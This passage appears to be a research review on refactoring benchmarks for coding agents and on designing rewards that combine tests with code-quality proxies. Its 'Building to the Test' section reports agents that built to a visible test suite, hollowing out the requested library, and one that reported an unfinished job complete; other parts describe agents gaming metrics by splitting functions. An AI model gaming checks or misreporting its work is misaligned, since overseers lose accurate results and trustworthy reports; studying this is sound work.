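*SmellBench* avoids the uncertainty about which problem matters by having a coding agent add code smells to clean code from seven popular Python repositories while keeping the programs working. It discarded cases that had no relevant tests or still failed them after the agent tried to repair the code. This left 294 cases with seven kinds of smell, and the original code serves as the reference solution.

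The guided version of the instructions names the files and the kind of smell, and the targeted version also names the methods and classes. Both give the agent less freedom than a CodeTaste focus area does, because the agent knows that a particular smell exists and roughly where it is. Even so, the best combination of model and harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Qwen Code, scored only 50.34 out of 100 for eliminating the smells.

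| Measure | Best agent | Original clean code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tests passed | 93.9 | 100 |
| Correct class or method identified | 88.8 | 100 |
| Code quality | 69.3 | 95.9 |
| Structural soundness | 64.1 | 96.3 |
| Coordination across files | 51.4 | 98.8 |
| Smell elimination | 50.3 | 96.6 |

The last four scores come from a model judge, so the usual doubts about such judges apply. Its near-perfect scores for the original code show that it recognizes a complete solution, but not that its scores for partial solutions are accurate. Still, it scored coordination across files lower than code quality in all 12 combinations of model and harness. For example, if the repeated email check also appeared in a second file, an agent that merged only the copies in `accounts.py` would have found and improved the right function, but the smell would remain.

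Planted smells are useful for testing whether an agent can find and completely remove a known problem. Each case is free of the bug fixes and new features that clutter real commits, and the researchers can produce as many cases as they need. A model may well have read the answers in training, because they are the original code of popular public repositories. The researchers' argument that new cases prevent this is therefore only partly true.

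In SmellBench, each smell exists only because an agent planted it, so removing it is always right. In a real project, duplicated code may have survived because two teams needed different behavior, or because an old customer depends on one copy. A developer has to find out whether such a reason still applies before deciding to merge the copies. SmellBench's cases also reflect a model's idea of what bad code looks like. SmellBench mentions Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of an agent capable of planting the smells, and if that model planted all of them, it may have had an advantage in removing them.

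### What agents refactor in real projects

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of agents' refactorings outside benchmarks. It covers 14,998 commits from 1,613 open-source Java projects. OpenAI's Codex produced 89% of the commits, and Devin, Cursor and Claude Code produced the rest. RefactoringMiner, the tool that SWE-Refactor uses for grading, found 51,412 refactoring operations in these commits.

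Some figures from an earlier version of this study still circulate. *Here's where AI coding agents are delivering reliable code refactoring*, which Pearson wrote for the software company LinearB, summarized that version and concluded that agents are good at routine cleanup but limited in architectural work. In the revised study, agents look much more like human developers.

| Share of refactoring operations | Agents, earlier version | Agents, revised version | Humans |
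|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-level | 35.8% | 27.6% | 24.4% |
| Medium-level | 21.2% | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| High-level | 43.0% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| In commits without a stated aim of refactoring | 53.9% | 36.6% | Not reported |

Low-level operations, such as renaming a local variable, stay inside a function. High-level operations change only the outside of a function or class, such as its name or location. Medium-level operations, such as Extract Method, change both. Renaming a method therefore counts as high-level, even though it isn't an architectural change. In commits that stated a refactoring aim, renames of variables, attributes, parameters and methods together made up 22% of the agents' operations, and Extract Method made up 3%.

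The stated reasons for these commits differ more from those of human developers. Horikawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini assign each commit a main motive, based on its message, the pull request title and the kinds of refactoring in it. Maintainability was the main motive for 52.5% of the agents' commits and readability for 28.1%. Removing duplication accounted for only 1.1% and making code reusable for 4.6%, compared with 13.7% and 12.9% for human developers.

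The small numbers for duplication and reuse fit the CodeTaste results, but the comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from Microsoft research published in 2014. "Maintainability" is also vague enough to cover almost any refactoring, and it was involved in 6 of the 16 cases where GPT-4.1-mini disagreed with human reviewers about the motive. A model that writes "improve maintainability" in a commit message may be using a stock phrase.

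The measured effects were small. Medium-level refactorings shortened the affected classes by a median of about 15 lines and lowered the combined complexity of their methods by about 2. Low-level edits shortened methods by less than half a line, and high-level edits had almost no measurable effect. The median change in the number of code smells was zero, but the averages were lower after the commits, which suggests that a few commits removed many smells and most removed none.

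Even the improvements may overstate the benefit, because Horikawa and colleagues measured each class separately. When an agent moves 80 lines into a new class, the old class gets 80 lines shorter, but the project stays the same size. But a good rename can help readers without changing any of these metrics. Human refactorings don't reliably remove smells either. In a study of 23 projects cited by Horikawa and colleagues, Cedrim and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of refactorings removed smells and over 30% introduced new ones.

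The 36.6% of refactoring operations in commits without a stated refactoring aim probably include many that agents made while fixing a bug or adding a feature. Such mixed commits are harder to review because the reviewer has to separate intended changes in behavior from edits that should not change it. But the figure depends on a broad list of keywords in commit messages, which includes "fix" and "add". GPT-4.1-mini classified 11.4% of the commits with a supposed refactoring aim as bug fixes.

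Horikawa and colleagues conclude that unannounced refactoring is more sporadic than announced refactoring, but their comparison group includes 9,209 commits with no refactoring. Among commits that contain refactoring, those that don't announce it average about 10 operations each, compared with about 8 for those that do.

For most of these commits, nobody knows whether the agent or a developer chose the refactoring. A developer may have asked for it with a prompt such as "rename these variables for consistency". The unannounced refactorings are more likely to reflect the agents' own choices, since the developers had probably asked for something else. But the study breaks down refactoring types, motives and effects only for the commits that announced a refactoring.

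## Does code that scores better make later changes easier?

A shorter class or a lower complexity score is only useful if it helps whoever changes the code next, and researchers can test that directly. They take the code before and after a refactoring, give both versions to the same agents or programmers, ask for the same further changes, and compare the results. For old code $C$, new code $C'$ and a set $F$ of future tasks, the gain in success is

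$$
\Delta=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\bigl(s(C',f)-s(C,f)\bigr)
$$

where $s(C,f)$ is the share of attempts at task $f$ that succeed when they start from $C$. Researchers can compare costs, such as the tokens an agent uses, in the same way. A do-nothing patch has an expected gain of zero, and so does renaming `email` to `addr` to fool a duplication detector.

The comparison can still be misleading. If a refactoring drops a check that no test covers, as in the JGit example, a later task that relies on the check will fail even if the new layout is better. The result also depends on the choice of future tasks, because a shared function like `clean_email` makes some changes easier and others harder.

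The agent's skill matters too, because a strong agent may succeed on both versions and a weak one may fail on both. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about 92% of their hidden tests however messy the code was, which left little room for improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed so few that they left it out of the analysis.

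### The same program, cleaner and messier

Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, the company that makes SonarQube. They built six pairs of Java and Python repositories. The two versions in each pair do the same thing, but one triggers far fewer SonarQube warnings. For three private company codebases, an agent made clean code messier by copying logic, adding dead code and folding helper functions into their callers. For three public projects, an agent fixed SonarQube's warnings. The tests had to keep passing in both cases.

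They then wrote 33 tasks that describe only visible behavior, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total. The table shows how results on the cleaner version differed from those on the messier one.

| Tasks | Number | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
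| Changes across several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one complex function or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Controls, in code that is the same in both versions | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

The agent didn't succeed more often on cleaner code, but it did less work. It used 8.5% fewer output tokens and returned less often to files it had edited. Some of the difference in token use could be noise. On the control tasks, where the code the agent needed was identical in both versions, it used 3.8% more input tokens on the cleaner version. On the other tasks, the cleaner version needed fewer input tokens in only 16 of 27 cases. The drop in returns to edited files is more convincing because it occurred in all six repositories. Returns also fell by 75% on the controls, but that drop comes from just three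 rereads on one task.

Two of the tasks show why fixing warnings helps in some places and not in others. BCEL, a library for analyzing Java bytecode, had two functions that each contained a `switch` statement several hundred lines long. The cleanup replaced each function with a short one that calls about ten named helpers. When the agent later had to add a note to BCEL's output, it searched for the right helper by name and used 35% fewer input tokens than on the original code. In Genie, a system that launches computing jobs, the cleanup extracted helpers around the launch code but left the main logic unchanged. When the agent later had to add a limit on active jobs, it used 8% more input tokens than on the original code.

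SonarSource sells a code analyzer, so it has a commercial interest in the value of clean code, and Trivedi and Schmitt chose the repositories and wrote every task themselves. However, they report an unchanged pass rate, and an improvement would have been better for selling the analyzer.

### Building on an agent's code instead of a developer's

A second kind of experiment compares code by who wrote it rather than by its score. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* uses a benchmark called SWE-Maintain, in which each episode consists of three successive changes from a project's history. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

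The share of tasks that agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. When the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because at the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction.

The researchers then divided the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed all the tests from earlier changes. Each figure is the success rate on the agent's code minus the rate on the developers' code.

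| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |

Most of the loss therefore comes from bugs and missing features that the agent left behind. In one case, an agent wrote a function that split text into lines incorrectly, then copied the mistake into the next feature. When the inherited code passed its tests, neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers conclude that agents' technical debt consists mainly of failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain.

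The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The researchers removed tasks that the earlier code had already solved or that they couldn't check, which left 619 pairs. Among these, the 95% interval for the new task alone runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6, so a modest disadvantage is still possible. The changes were also small. The developers' typical patch edited 17 lines in one file, which gives an agent little opportunity to choose a bad design. The researchers also excluded pure refactorings.

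None of the six tested properties of the agent's code, including its size and cognitive complexity, predicted when that code would hinder the next task, but there were only 36 such cases. Simpler code was, however, more common in the 53 cases in which the agent succeeded only on its own version.

One case looks like a real difference in design. Developers had to make the scheduling library parse_crontab work with Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 had. They defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. At the third change, newer code in the file used the shared names. The agent's version didn't define them, so 8 of 10 tests failed.

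Even this example slightly favors the developers, because the newer code came from the project's own history, where the shared names were available. Programmers working on the agent's version would have noticed that the names were missing and written something else.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out broken starting code. Their method, CodeThread, takes a task from an existing benchmark and removes the bodies of the functions that the task will change. An agent rewrites them from a description. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the developers' original code passed and doesn't already solve the task. The same agent then attempts the task on both its own version and the original.

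Four models did worse on the agent-written code than on the developers' version in 12 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points. To find the cause, Patel and colleagues analyzed 405 cases in which a model succeeded on only one of the two versions. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that success on only the developers' version becomes more likely as the feature increases.

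| How the agent's version differed | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Higher Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| More lines | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Different input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| More lines in the patch for the next task | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |

The familiar metrics, measured on the starting code, don't explain the gap, though the intervals for complexity are wide enough to include a sizable effect in either direction. The length of the next patch does predict failure, but nobody knows that length until an agent has made the change.

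Different input checks change a function's behavior. For example, the original function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version returns `None` and continues. The existing tests missed these differences. A model judge traced the later failure directly to such a difference in about a fifth of the cases it examined. CodeThread's gap therefore comes at least partly from incomplete tests, which brings its result closer to SWE-Maintain's.

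Neither experiment provides much evidence about the decisions that make refactoring difficult. In CodeThread, the agent received the names and inputs of the functions it had to fill in, so the developers had already decided how to divide the code.

### Are edits to low-scoring code riskier?

CodeScene's own research reports a clearer link between scores and later edits. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), models refactored programs with healthy and unhealthy Code Health scores. Five medium-sized models all broke the tests significantly less often on the healthy code, from about 15% less often for the weakest model to 30% for the strongest.

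Claude Sonnet broke 13.2% of the healthy programs and 16.0% of the unhealthy ones. The interval for that difference includes zero, but Sonnet's sample was only a fifth as large as the other models', so the result doesn't show that unhealthy code has no effect on stronger agents.

Apart from CodeScene's interest in the outcome, the main problem is that the two groups contain different programs. Low-scoring code may do a harder job, and it might stay hard to edit even after someone raises its score. A team could reasonably use these results to choose which agent edits to review more closely, but they are weaker support for rewarding an agent whenever Code Health rises. Trivedi and Schmitt's smaller study is better suited to that question because it varies how clean a program is without changing what it does.

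### Does lower complexity pay off as a program grows?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) has agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend each one several times, for a total of 196 stages. One program is a code search tool that starts with exact matches in Python files and later has to support more languages and search by syntax. An agent that has written Python-specific logic throughout the program will have a lot to rewrite. The agent starts each stage with no memory of the earlier conversation, so it has only its own code to work from.

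The benchmark tracks two quality measures. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function $f$ counts in proportion to its complexity $CC$ and the square root of its number of lines $L$:

$$
\text{erosion}=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10}CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{f}CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}}
$$

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

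Both measures usually got worse as agents extended their programs, with erosion rising in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Averaged over all stages, agents' code had an erosion of 0.68 and a verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python repositories. The comparison is imperfect because the agents wrote small command-line programs, while the repositories include large frameworks maintained for years. But the repositories' scores also got worse more slowly over their histories.

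The newest models have improved only a little at the task itself. GPT-5.5, the best model in the paper, passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. These are the four highest-ranked runs on an undated leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a company that helped fund the benchmark:

| Model and effort setting | New and earlier tests all pass | New tests all pass | Erosion | Cost per stage |
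|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | $1.33 |

Orlanski and colleagues tried to reduce erosion with a prompt that lists bad habits to avoid. If erosion makes a program harder to extend, reducing it should help agents at later stages. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across three models, that share fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and every model cost more per stage. The extra instructions may have distracted the agents, which could have hidden a benefit from the cleaner code.

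*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) controlled for much of that distraction. Four models worked on 35 SlopCodeBench problems under two conditions. In one, whenever an agent changed code, it received a message listing the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and the changed lines that its own tests didn't run. In the control condition, agents received the same general instructions without the measurements.

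| Model | Erosion in control group | Change in erosion | Change in hidden tests passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.43 | −0.43 | −2.4 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.53 | −0.50 | 0.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −5.8 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −0.69 | −2.8 points |

The feedback removed almost all the erosion, but the finished programs didn't pass more hidden tests. No single model's change in the last column is statistically significant. The combined estimate is a change of −1.7 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1, and some of the researchers' other analyses suggest a small but real loss.

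This experiment closely resembles training with a complexity reward, because the agents worked to lower a metric and then had to extend the resulting code. Part of the explanation is that erosion is easy to lower by splitting functions. A program consisting only of the order-processing function with 12 decisions would have an erosion of 1. Splitting that function into `part_1`, `part_2` and `part_3` would lower the erosion to 0.

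Chapados and colleagues checked for this by moving single-use helpers back into their callers in both groups. For the three models with substantial erosion, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained. But the total number of branches fell by 14% to 21% for the same models, so the feedback did more than move code around.

The researchers still expect simpler code to make later changes easier in larger programs with longer histories. This is plausible because an agent can read most of a small program before changing it. They also point out that many failures come from misreading the specification, which simpler code can't prevent. The agents also kept receiving messages during the later stages, and the effort of responding to them could have offset some of the benefit of better structure.

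### Checks that anticipate the next change

A grader can check whether the edited code would accommodate a change that an expert expects, instead of running future tasks. For *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 21 small C++ repositories, each with ordinary tests and a hidden structural check for a particular design problem, such as duplicated logic or unnecessary dependencies between modules.

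In one task, the agent has to extend an `add` function, step by step, to handle four kinds of number. Of the 23 combinations of model and setup that the researchers tested, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each kind. These copies pass all the tests but fail the structural check, which requires one general version:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

The template would handle a fifth kind of number without new code. But it also accepts two pieces of text and joins them together, while the four separate functions would reject text. Which design is better depends on whether the program will need more kinds of number or more protection against mistakes.

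Of the 483 attempts, 13.3% passed the ordinary tests but failed the structural check. The average setup solved 36.2% of the tasks and the best solved 57.1%. Success was lowest on tasks about controlling dependencies (4.3%) and keeping separate jobs in separate components (15.2%). These tasks are closer to the architectural decisions in CodeTaste, where agents also did poorly, than to a rename.

The checks can be narrow. In one task, the agent has to add a short way to write filters, such as `status=open, priority=3`, to a program that already has code for validating filters. Part of the check searches for `std::stoi`, a standard function that turns text into a number, as a sign that the agent wrote a second validator instead of reusing the existing one. An agent could write a second validator with `std::from_chars` and still pass that part of the check.

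### The price of using later changes as a reward

Suppose a grader gives each version of the code three future tasks and runs each task four times. Eight attempts at a refactoring, plus the original code for comparison, make nine versions and 108 runs. At GPT-5.5's average of $1.51 per SlopCodeBench stage, the runs would cost about $163 for one refactoring task, or about $930,000 for RefactorForge's 5,704 tasks, not including the cost of doing the refactorings.

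Twelve runs per version would also be far too few to detect the differences in these studies. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, when an agent ran ten times on the same task and code, the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. With that much variation, a grader would need well over 100 runs on each version to distinguish a 7% reduction from chance. Builders can more realistically use later changes to evaluate a finished model, or to test whether a proxy that takes less compute should be rewarded at all.

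An agent could game this reward too. In SWE-Maintain, an agent was more likely to succeed only on its own code when its earlier edits had touched functions the next task needed. An agent trained on future tasks might learn to guess them and fill the code with options nobody asked for. The tasks would have to stay hidden and vary enough that guessing doesn't help.

### Easier for agents, easier for people?

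Some of the same things help agents and people understand code. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an experiment by Le and colleagues in which GPT-4o's accuracy at summarizing classes fell from 87.3% to 58.7% after the researchers replaced informative names with uninformative ones. A function named after the operation it performs would probably also help a programmer looking for that operation in BCEL. In the human experiments that Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined, people generally took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity.

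But an agent's success on messy code doesn't show that the mess is harmless to people, who can't reread a function of several hundred lines in seconds. Agents in SWE-Maintain and SlopCodeBench also start each task with no memory of the last one, so they are more like new employees than longtime maintainers. A refactoring that moves everything to more logical places could save an agent tokens on every task and still slow down an experienced maintainer for months.

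Patel and colleagues didn't test human developers because they would have had to recruit many of them, and they suggest starting with a small selection of tasks. Half of Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs come from public projects, so programmers could attempt the same tasks on the cleaner and messier versions. The BCEL and Genie tasks would be good ones to start with, because they would show whether the cleanup that helped the agent also helps people, and whether the cleanup that didn't help the agent slows people down.

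## How can tests and quality signals be combined into one reward?

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each attempt, so a builder with both a test suite and a quality proxy must decide how much a good score on one can make up for a bad score on the other. The easiest method is a weighted sum. Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums were common in the more than 50 papers they surveyed, and Yao and colleagues used one to train REAL. The main alternative is a gate, which rewards quality only if every test passes.

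### A weighted sum and a gate

Let $t$ be the share of tests that a patch passes, $q$ its proxy score from 0 to 1, and $q_0$ the proxy score of the original code. With a quality weight $w$, the two rewards are

$$
R_{\text{sum}}=(1-w)\,t+w\,q
\qquad\qquad
R_{\text{gate}}=\mathbf{1}[t=1]\cdot\max(0,\;q-q_0)
$$

The gate subtracts $q_0$ so that unchanged code gets no reward. The maximum ensures that a working patch never scores below a broken one, even if it lowers the proxy.

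Suppose an agent makes four attempts to tidy a file that contains the email functions and the order-processing function. The first attempt changes nothing. The second splits the order-processing function into `part_1`, `part_2` and `part_3`. The third merges the email checks into `clean_email`. The fourth produces the neatest code but drops a case the program needs, and fails 1 of 50 tests. The scores in this table are invented, and the sum uses $w=0.5$.

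| Patch | Tests passed ($t$) | Proxy score ($q$) | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Arbitrary split | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Sound consolidation | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Tidy but broken | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0 |

With the sum, the broken patch gets the highest reward, because its failed test subtracts 0.01 while its higher proxy score adds 0.25 compared with the original code. With the gate, quality points can't offset the failed test, so the broken patch gets no reward. But the arbitrary split scores higher than the sound consolidation, because the gate keeps the proxy's ranking of working patches even when that ranking is misleading.

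Lowering the quality weight below about 9% would also put the arbitrary split ahead of the broken patch here. But no fixed weight is safe for every repository. In a suite of 1,000 tests, a single failure lowers $t$ by only 0.001, so the weight would have to be below about 0.5%.

The pass rate is a poor measure of damage for other reasons too. *CodeLift* (2026), which studies repository tests as training signals, points out that most of a pass-rate reward comes from keeping existing functionality, and that nearly every sampled patch passes most of the tests. A patch can therefore have a high pass rate while failing every hard test. Some tests also run the same code on many inputs and count once for each input, so they can outweigh the only test of an important edge case. These problems are worst in refactoring, where all the behavior tests pass from the start.

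In their survey, Masud and colleagues advise against summing rewards in a way that lets proxy scores offset failed execution. They recommend using test results to gate, calibrate or filter the proxy scores instead. Their example is Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only if the resulting code passes its tests. Few of the surveyed systems do anything like this. The advice is based on published designs, and the survey includes no new experiments, so the advice needs support from other sources.

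In *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems correctly and in at most 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit was much easier than answering correctly. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model went over the limit. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, changing its weight had a steadier effect.

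With GRPO, this gate raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. In refactoring, a similar gate might lead to fewer broken programs but slower gains in the quality score. However, answer length is a much simpler property than design, and it can be measured exactly.

### When the gate itself is wrong

A test that wrongly rejects a good refactoring takes away the whole reward under a gate, but only a point or two under a sum. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls a test-based reward faithful only when passing the tests corresponds to success on the intended task. In its experiments, flawed tasks were much more common among those a model never solved, and filtering out flawed tasks made training more efficient. A builder who uses a gate should therefore check a task with no successes for grading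 faults before assuming it is hard.

The gate also gives no information when every attempt fails. If eight attempts at a large refactoring each break something, they all earn 0, whether they fail 1 test or 40. A builder could instead give a failing patch a reward of $-(1-t)$, so that the broken patch in the table earns −0.02. Patches that fail fewer tests would then score higher, but still below unchanged code. But on the hardest tasks, where almost every real attempt breaks something, leaving the code unchanged would earn the highest reward in the group.

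### Why a small weight doesn't make a weak proxy harmless

A builder who doubts a proxy may want to include it with a tiny weight, on the assumption that it will then have a tiny effect. With GRPO, that assumption can fail completely. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ in a group of attempts at the same task into an advantage:

$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}
$$

Training makes choices that led to a positive advantage more likely and those that led to a negative advantage less likely. The division puts easy and hard tasks on a common scale.

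Now take a group that contains only the three working patches. They all have $t=1$, so the weighted sum gives each of them $(1-w)+wq_i$. Subtracting the mean removes the first term, and the standard deviation is proportional to $w$:

$$
A_i=\frac{w\,(q_i-\bar q)}{w\,\sigma_q}=\frac{q_i-\bar q}{\sigma_q}
$$

Here $\bar q$ is the mean proxy score, about 0.567, and $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation, about 0.125. The advantages are −1.34 for the unchanged code, 1.07 for the arbitrary split and 0.27 for the consolidation. They are the same at a weight of 0.5 and at 0.001, and the gate produces them too. (Implementations usually add a very small constant to the denominator, which matters only when the rewards are almost identical.)

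The size of the quality differences also cancels out. Three working patches with proxy scores of 0.600, 0.601 and 0.602 would get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a difference that no programmer would notice would become a strong training signal.

The small weight does work as intended when the attempts differ widely on the tests. If we add a fourth attempt that fails every test and has a proxy score of 0.40, and set $w$ to 0.05, the failing attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, and the three working patches get 0.56, 0.59 and 0.58. The agent then learns to keep the tests passing and learns very little from the proxy.

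The proxy's influence depends on how often every attempt in a group passes. If each of eight attempts has an independent 70% chance of passing, all eight pass in about 6% of groups. If the chance is 95%, all eight pass in about 66% of groups. The better an agent gets at preserving behavior, the more its training depends on the proxy, even if the proxy's weight stays the same. In refactoring, pass rates get high early in training, because the code passes before the agent edits it and small edits seldom break it.

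Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a counterpart to this effect in groups where every attempt failed. In ALFWorld, a text-based environment, agents earned 10 for completing a task, plus small rewards based on how well they predicted what they would see next. When all the attempts in a group failed, the prediction reward was almost the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled that difference up to full size. Wang tried prediction weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three agents ended up completing 0% or 1% of their tasks, although prediction accuracy in such collapsed runs approached 100%. Removing only the division restored normal performance.

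The same algebra applies to groups that all pass, but Wang's experiment, reported in a single-author paper, used models of up to 8 billion parameters on tasks unrelated to refactoring. The cancellation also happens only if the small reward accounts for most of the differences within the group. A quality proxy may be less harmful than Wang's prediction reward, because some ways of raising its score improve the code.

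Removing the division makes the weight matter again. At $w=0.05$, the three working patches would get −0.008, 0.007 and 0.002. But the agent may learn nothing from a signal that small. When Liu and colleagues removed the division while training a small model to call software tools, the model used the required output format correctly in 0% of cases, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

Their own method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by the weights, adds them and then normalizes the totals across a whole batch of tasks. In the group of three working patches, the test reward would contribute nothing and the quality reward would count in proportion to its weight. How much the weight matters then depends on the other tasks in the batch. If nearly every group in the batch passes all its tests, however, the last step stretches the quality signal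 again for the same reason as before, so averaging over more tasks only delays the problem.

### Agents build what the checker can see

A gate can also reward work that passes the tests but omits most of the assignment. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table from the React web framework as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. A hidden suite of 222 tests checked the table's behavior. The tests needed a page to click on, so they ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

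In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other twelve, the agents could run the suite and see the name and result of each test, but not its code. Eleven of the twelve passed 221 or 222 tests. Yet in seven of the twelve, the agent had put at least part of the tested behavior directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version of that part was either unused or missing. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library and reported the job complete.

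Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run with a perfect score, they replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a library that the page did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Claude also dropped other good practices when it had access to the tests. All three runs without access included 10 or 11 test files of their own, the settings needed to publish the library, and strict type checking. None of the six runs with access included its own tests or the publishing settings, and only one had strict type checking. This happened even in the four runs where the page used the library properly.

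The study covers one task and two agents, and none of the runs involved training, so it can't show how common the behavior is or how fast a reward would strengthen it. But the agents responded this strongly to the tests even though they were not rewarded for passing them. In half of the runs with access to the tests, the instructions described them as a development aid and not the goal.

### What could make the gate harder to game?

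No remedy covers every weakness, and each one makes some good refactorings harder to reward.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Structural check as a second gate | Unfinished or missing edits | Someone has to choose the design in advance, and other good designs may fail |
| Several dissimilar proxies | Tricks that raise only one score | More signals to balance, with shared blind spots left open |
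| Penalty for needless edits | Large rewrites with little benefit | Worthwhile large refactorings earn less |
| Cap on proxy gains | Pushing a score to an extreme | No preference among patches above the cap |
| Hidden or rotating criteria | Writing code to fit a visible checklist | Agents may fail on requirements that nobody told them |
| Human spot checks | Common tricks that a reader recognizes | Reviewers' time, and rare tricks get through |
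| Halt triggered by an independent measure | Long training on a proxy that no longer tracks quality | Repeated evaluation and some false alarms |

Structural checks have the best direct support. In SWE-Refactor, 97 attempts passed the tests without containing the requested refactoring, and a structural check used as a second gate would reject all of them. The disabling trick from Ma and colleagues suggests a check that depends less on exact names. To find out whether `register` and `invite` both use `clean_email`, a grader could make that function accept everything and rerun the tests for invalid addresses. The tests of both callers should fail. If the `invite` test still passes, `invite` has its own copy of the validation. This works only where the tests cover the behavior.

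Adding a second proxy helps only if the two proxies fail in different ways. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains models to write unit tests. Its reward includes the share of deliberate errors that the tests catch but gives no weight to code coverage, because coverage is a weaker measure that closely tracks the first and encourages empty assertions that run a line without checking it. A complexity score and a judge that reads the code for duplicated logic overlap less, but both could still rate code highly when it has been split arbitrarily into well-named parts.

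Several signals are also hard to balance. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a model on two rewards. When it added them before normalizing, one had 10 to 20 times as much influence on the updates as the other. The reward that varied more from attempt to attempt dominated, regardless of the intended weights. Normalizing each reward separately gave the two similar influence. Even then, improving on one goal can make another worse. Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for programs that run without errors, to GRPO training on programming problems. The share of faulty programs on one benchmark fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 14.2% to 19.3%.

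### Penalties, caps and hidden criteria

A penalty for changed lines can reverse the ranking of the arbitrary split and the consolidation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the split changes 80 lines and the consolidation 12, and the grader subtracts 0.002 per line. The split's reward falls from 0.30 to 0.14 and the consolidation's from 0.20 to about 0.18. But the developers' refactorings in CodeTaste changed 2,605 lines on average, and at the same rate a refactoring of that size would lose more than 5 points from a reward that can't exceed 1. The grader would need a different allowance for each task, perhaps based on the size of a reference solution. The penalty also can't distinguish needlessly moved code from necessary changes to callers.

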